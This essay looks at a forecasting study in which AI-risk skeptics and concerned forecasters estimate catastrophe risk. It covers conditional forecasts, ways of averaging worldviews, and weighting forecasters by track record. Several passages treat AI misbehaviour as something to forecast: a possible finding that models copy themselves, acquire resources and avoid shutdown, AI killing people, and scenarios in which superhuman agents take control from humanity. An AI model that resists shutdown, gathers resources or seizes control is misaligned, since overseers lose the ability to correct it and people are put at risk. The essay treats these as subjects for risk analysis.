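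### What could change their minds by 2030

The participants and organizers proposed about 250 events that might change people's estimates by 2030. As in the institute's conditional-trees study, forecasters estimated the chance of each selected event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

The event that would most reduce the disagreement between the groups is a finding by METR, or a similar organization, that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

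Even this question would do little to resolve the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. Yael would move to 30.5% if METR made the finding and to 19.4% if it did not, while Blake would stay at about 0.2% either way. The gap between them would be about 30 percentage points with the finding and about 19 without it. The researchers weighted these gaps by a 22% chance of the finding, a compromise between Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%. This gave an expected gap of about 21.5 points, roughly 5% less than the initial 22.7.

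That small reduction depends on using 22% as the chance of the finding. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points because, by the law of total probability, Yael's two conditional forecasts, weighted by that probability, must average to the original 22.9%. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to about 21 points. The question is expected to narrow the disagreement only if Yael has overestimated the chance of the finding.

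Resolving some questions would push the groups further apart in expectation. One asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates by 2030. A concerned participant called Riley would drop from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their estimates. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of new evidence.

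These conditional forecasts are fragile. One question concerned two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on their forecasts, this was one of the most alarming possibilities for them. After about an hour on the same question, the group's median forecast of catastrophe went *down* if the deaths occurred. The researchers also asked about events one at a time, so nobody knows how participants would react to several at once.

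### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about dates

Both groups expected powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, to exist by 2100. The skeptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

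The skeptics expected the last few important tasks to need people for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones. Their median estimate of the chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely used was about 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

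| Chance of a bad outcome | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up. A survey that stops at 2100 includes most of the danger that the concerned group sees, but a much smaller share of the danger that the skeptics see. The groups therefore disagree partly about when the danger would come, even though they agree about when powerful AI is likely to exist.

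The groups disagree about extinction, despite the similar figures in the last row. The skeptics gave a 0.02% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the concerned group gave 12%. The skeptics gave a 4% chance that misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by then, twice the concerned group's figure.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that some of the disagreement goes beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that the sudden end of a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years would be extraordinary. The concerned group had in mind the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and considered it extraordinary to expect humanity to survive alongside something more intelligent.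 The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the skeptics did, while the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior demonstrated.

A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the events needed for extinction, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the events needed for survival. Carlsmith's and Soares's framings differ in the same way. The researchers don't know why people favor one way of reasoning over the other, but suggest that training, personality and social incentives may all contribute.

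### Averaging whole worldviews

A mixture calculates each worldview's risk from that worldview's own answers, then averages only the final risks. In two invented worldviews, catastrophe requires AGI to arrive, alignment to be hard and society's response to fail. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| | AGI arrives | Alignment is hard | Response fails | Risk of catastrophe |
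|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldview A | 90% | 80% | 80% | 57.6% |
| Worldview B | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Average of each column | 60% | 45% | 45% | 29% |

Someone who thinks the two worldviews are equally likely to be right should put the risk at 29%, the average in the last column. Multiplying the averages of the first three columns gives only 12%. That calculation includes cases in which A is right about AGI and B is right about everything else, a combination found in neither worldview.

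Now suppose AGI arrives. Worldview A gave this event three times the probability that B did, so Bayes' rule raises the credence in A:

P(A | AGI) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

Given AGI, the risk is 64% under A and 1% under B, so the new total is 0.75 × 64% + 0.25 × 1%, or 48%. Someone using the averaged parameters would multiply 45% by 45% and get 20%, because they would not treat the existence of AGI as evidence about which worldview to believe. In the mixture, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 45% to 62.5% without any new alignment experiments. The same mechanism raised the later probabilities in the case of Aida and Bjorn.

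An event changes these credences only if the worldviews give it different probabilities. The study's skeptics, unlike worldview B, expected powerful AI by 2100 as strongly as the concerned group did, so its arrival by then would barely favor either side. Global economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 would be much more informative, since the concerned group gave it a median probability of 43% and the skeptics gave it 2%. An observer who treated each median as one forecaster's view and initially trusted both equally would have 96% credence in the concerned view after such a year.

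The METR question is also more informative for an observer than it appears from the gap between the forecasters. Someone who trusted Blake and Yael equally would put the risk at about 12%. If METR made the finding, the observer's credence in Yael would rise to 68%, because Yael thought the finding about twice as likely as Blake did, and the observer's risk estimate would rise to 21%. Without the finding, the estimate would fall to 9%. The finding would raise Yael's own estimate by only a third but the observer's by about four-fifths, because it is evidence about which forecaster to believe as well as about AI.

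### When to use the simple mean

The simple mean of the groups' final medians, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds for combining experts' overall judgments, and the simple mean of probabilities for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions. As an example of the second case, Sevilla gives two forecasts of transformative AI, one assuming it will come from methods like today's and the other assuming it will come from simulated brains. If the assumptions exclude one another and cover every possibility, the mean of the forecasts, weighted by the probability of each assumption, gives the overall probability by the law of total probability.

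A commenter objected that assumptions can overlap, and that a person's overall judgment is itself a kind of model. Sevilla tentatively replied that what matters is how much the forecasters' information differs. Two people with separate evidence for the same conclusion may justify a more extreme estimate than either gives alone, but averaging two incompatible accounts of the world shouldn't.

The rule clearly favors the simple mean for worldviews A and B. It is harder to apply to the groups in the study, because a participant's estimate may already allow for the other side being right. Suppose a concerned participant gives two-thirds credence to a picture of AI in which the risk is 30%, and one-third to the skeptics' picture. Their overall estimate will be about 20%. Using 20% as the risk under the concerned worldview would discount the risk twice for the chance that the skeptics are right.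 To avoid this, researchers could ask participants separately how likely their general picture of AI is to be right and what the risk would be if it is.

### Two worldviews in writing

In April 2025, two groups of writers published much fuller accounts of how AI might develop. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Scott Alexander and others, is a detailed story of the next few years. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* describes it as a prediction that ends with superhuman AI agents capable of taking control from humanity. In the story, AI automates coding and then AI research, which speeds up progress until superintelligence appears within about a year. Developers can't be sure what goals their systems have learned, and competition with China discourages them from slowing down to find out.

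The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, because people, companies and laws take time to adapt, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think people can stay in control through methods such as audits, monitoring and ordinary computer security, without relying on perfectly aligned models. They would prepare society to withstand many kinds of harm and avoid drastic measures that make sense only if superintelligence is near.

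In both accounts, the answers support one another. Slow adoption gives institutions time to respond, which makes imperfect alignment less dangerous, while fast automation of research takes that time away. A forecast that combined the speed in *AI 2027* with the safeguards in *AI as Normal Technology* would match neither account, and those safeguards might not work at that speed.

But these texts can't simply replace A and B in the table. *AI 2027* is one scenario with two endings, so it represents a wider set of possible futures that share its assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a recommendation as well as a forecast, and only the forecast can have a probability of being true. Someone could accept their policies as a precaution while doubting their predictions.

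### Hybrid views and clusters of opinion

Many people hold views that combine parts of worldviews A and B. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI will meet those expectations. The transformationalists include people who fear AGI and people who welcome it. Someone who welcomes AGI may agree with worldview A about its arrival and with worldview B about everything else.

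Fisher and Severini base their categories on a reading of the debate, not on a survey. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, likewise starts from two camps, "doomers" and "boomers", and sorts their disagreements on a popular podcast into definitions, facts, causes and morals. Field's survey is better evidence about experts, and it found two clusters of beliefs. However, people spread evenly between two extremes could produce the same correlations, so this finding doesn't prove that experts form two separate groups.

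The adversarial collaboration can't prove that forecasters fall into two camps, because its organizers chose people from opposite ends and left out the middle. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues found so much disagreement within each group that they think participants held many sets of views rather than two. Ten of the 22 participants thought economic growth above 15% would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. In the concerned group, six of the 11 members saw such growth as a sign of lower risk, perhaps because it would show that people could control very powerful AI.

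Hybrid worldviews can change the estimate a great deal. The earlier example could include two more worldviews. The enthusiast gives AGI a probability of 90% and each other step 10%. In the other, AGI has a probability of 30% and each other step 80%.

| Worldviews with equal credence | Total risk | Risk once AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 29% | 48% |
| A, B and the two hybrids | 19.5% | 32.5% |
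| Every combination of A's and B's answers | 12% | 20% |

With the two hybrids included, AGI's arrival is no longer evidence about alignment, because people who expected AGI are evenly divided on how hard alignment is. Its arrival still raises the risk, since catastrophe requires AGI. The last row has eight worldviews, one for each possible combination, and gives the same result as multiplying the averages. Multiplying averages therefore assumes that all the hybrids are as credible as the original two worldviews.

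### How many worldviews, and who sets the weights?

The number of worldviews can look arbitrary. Fisher and Severini divide each of their two camps into strong and weak versions, which makes four worldviews. If every worldview gets equal weight, adding one can change the total risk even when nothing about AI has changed. Splitting B into two nearly identical versions lowers the total from 29% to 19%, while splitting A instead raises it to 39%.

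The mistake is to give every item on the list the same weight. If B had 50% credence before the split, its two versions should share that 50%, and the total will stay at 29%. A split should change the estimate only if the new versions imply different risks, or if splitting B leads someone to reconsider it. For the same reason, the method works equally well when opinion is spread across dozens of intermediate views instead of neat clusters, provided each view has its own risk and a reasonable weight.

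The risk estimate still depends heavily on the weights. In the example, the mixture gives a 6% risk with 10% credence in A and a 52% risk with 90% credence. Averaging the parameters first and then multiplying the averages also requires weights, and the same two sets give 1% and 45%. The mixture shows more clearly that most of the disagreement is about one number, the credence in A.

### Can track records set the weights?

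Weighting forecasters by past accuracy seems fairer than weighting them equally or by personal sympathy. Sevilla found that the choice of weights affects accuracy much more than the averaging rule does, and that giving more weight to forecasters with good records helps in at least some cases.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but not on AI. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, compared with 24.6% for experts. Superforecasters had predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had predicted 2030. AI systems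 reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

If 9.7% and 24.6% were two forecasters' probabilities for a single event that then happened, an observer who had trusted them equally would now have 72% credence in the second forecaster. Three such events would raise that to 94% if they were independent. But a general speed-up in AI can make several forecasts wrong at once, so three misses may provide little more evidence than one. Both groups also gave low probabilities to what happened, which suggests that neither had a very good model of AI progress.

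Forecasts made only a year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with results on standard tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on several other tests, but their median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

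All these results are about how fast AI is improving. They are a reason to give less weight to worldviews that expected slow progress, but whether they should also raise estimates of alignment difficulty depends on the hybrids. Suppose the tournament's results justify putting 72% of the credence on worldviews that expect AGI. With only A and B, the total risk rises from 29% to 42%. With the two hybrids included, it rises only from 19.5% to 24%, because the enthusiasts predicted progress just as well as the pessimists did.

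Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right. I would extend that trust only to long-term forecasts that rely on the same assumptions as the successful short-term ones. Being right about benchmark scores is some reason to trust a forecaster on takeoff speed, but a much weaker reason to trust them on whether governments will act in time.

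Separate forecasting records on alignment and on society's response would help more. The concerned group did poorly in one respect on society's response. Its members often said that particular policies would barely change their risk estimates, but within weeks a few had substantially lowered their estimates because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI. The institute's later LEAP panel has forecast when governments will first restrict an AI release, which could be an early test of who best understands society's response.
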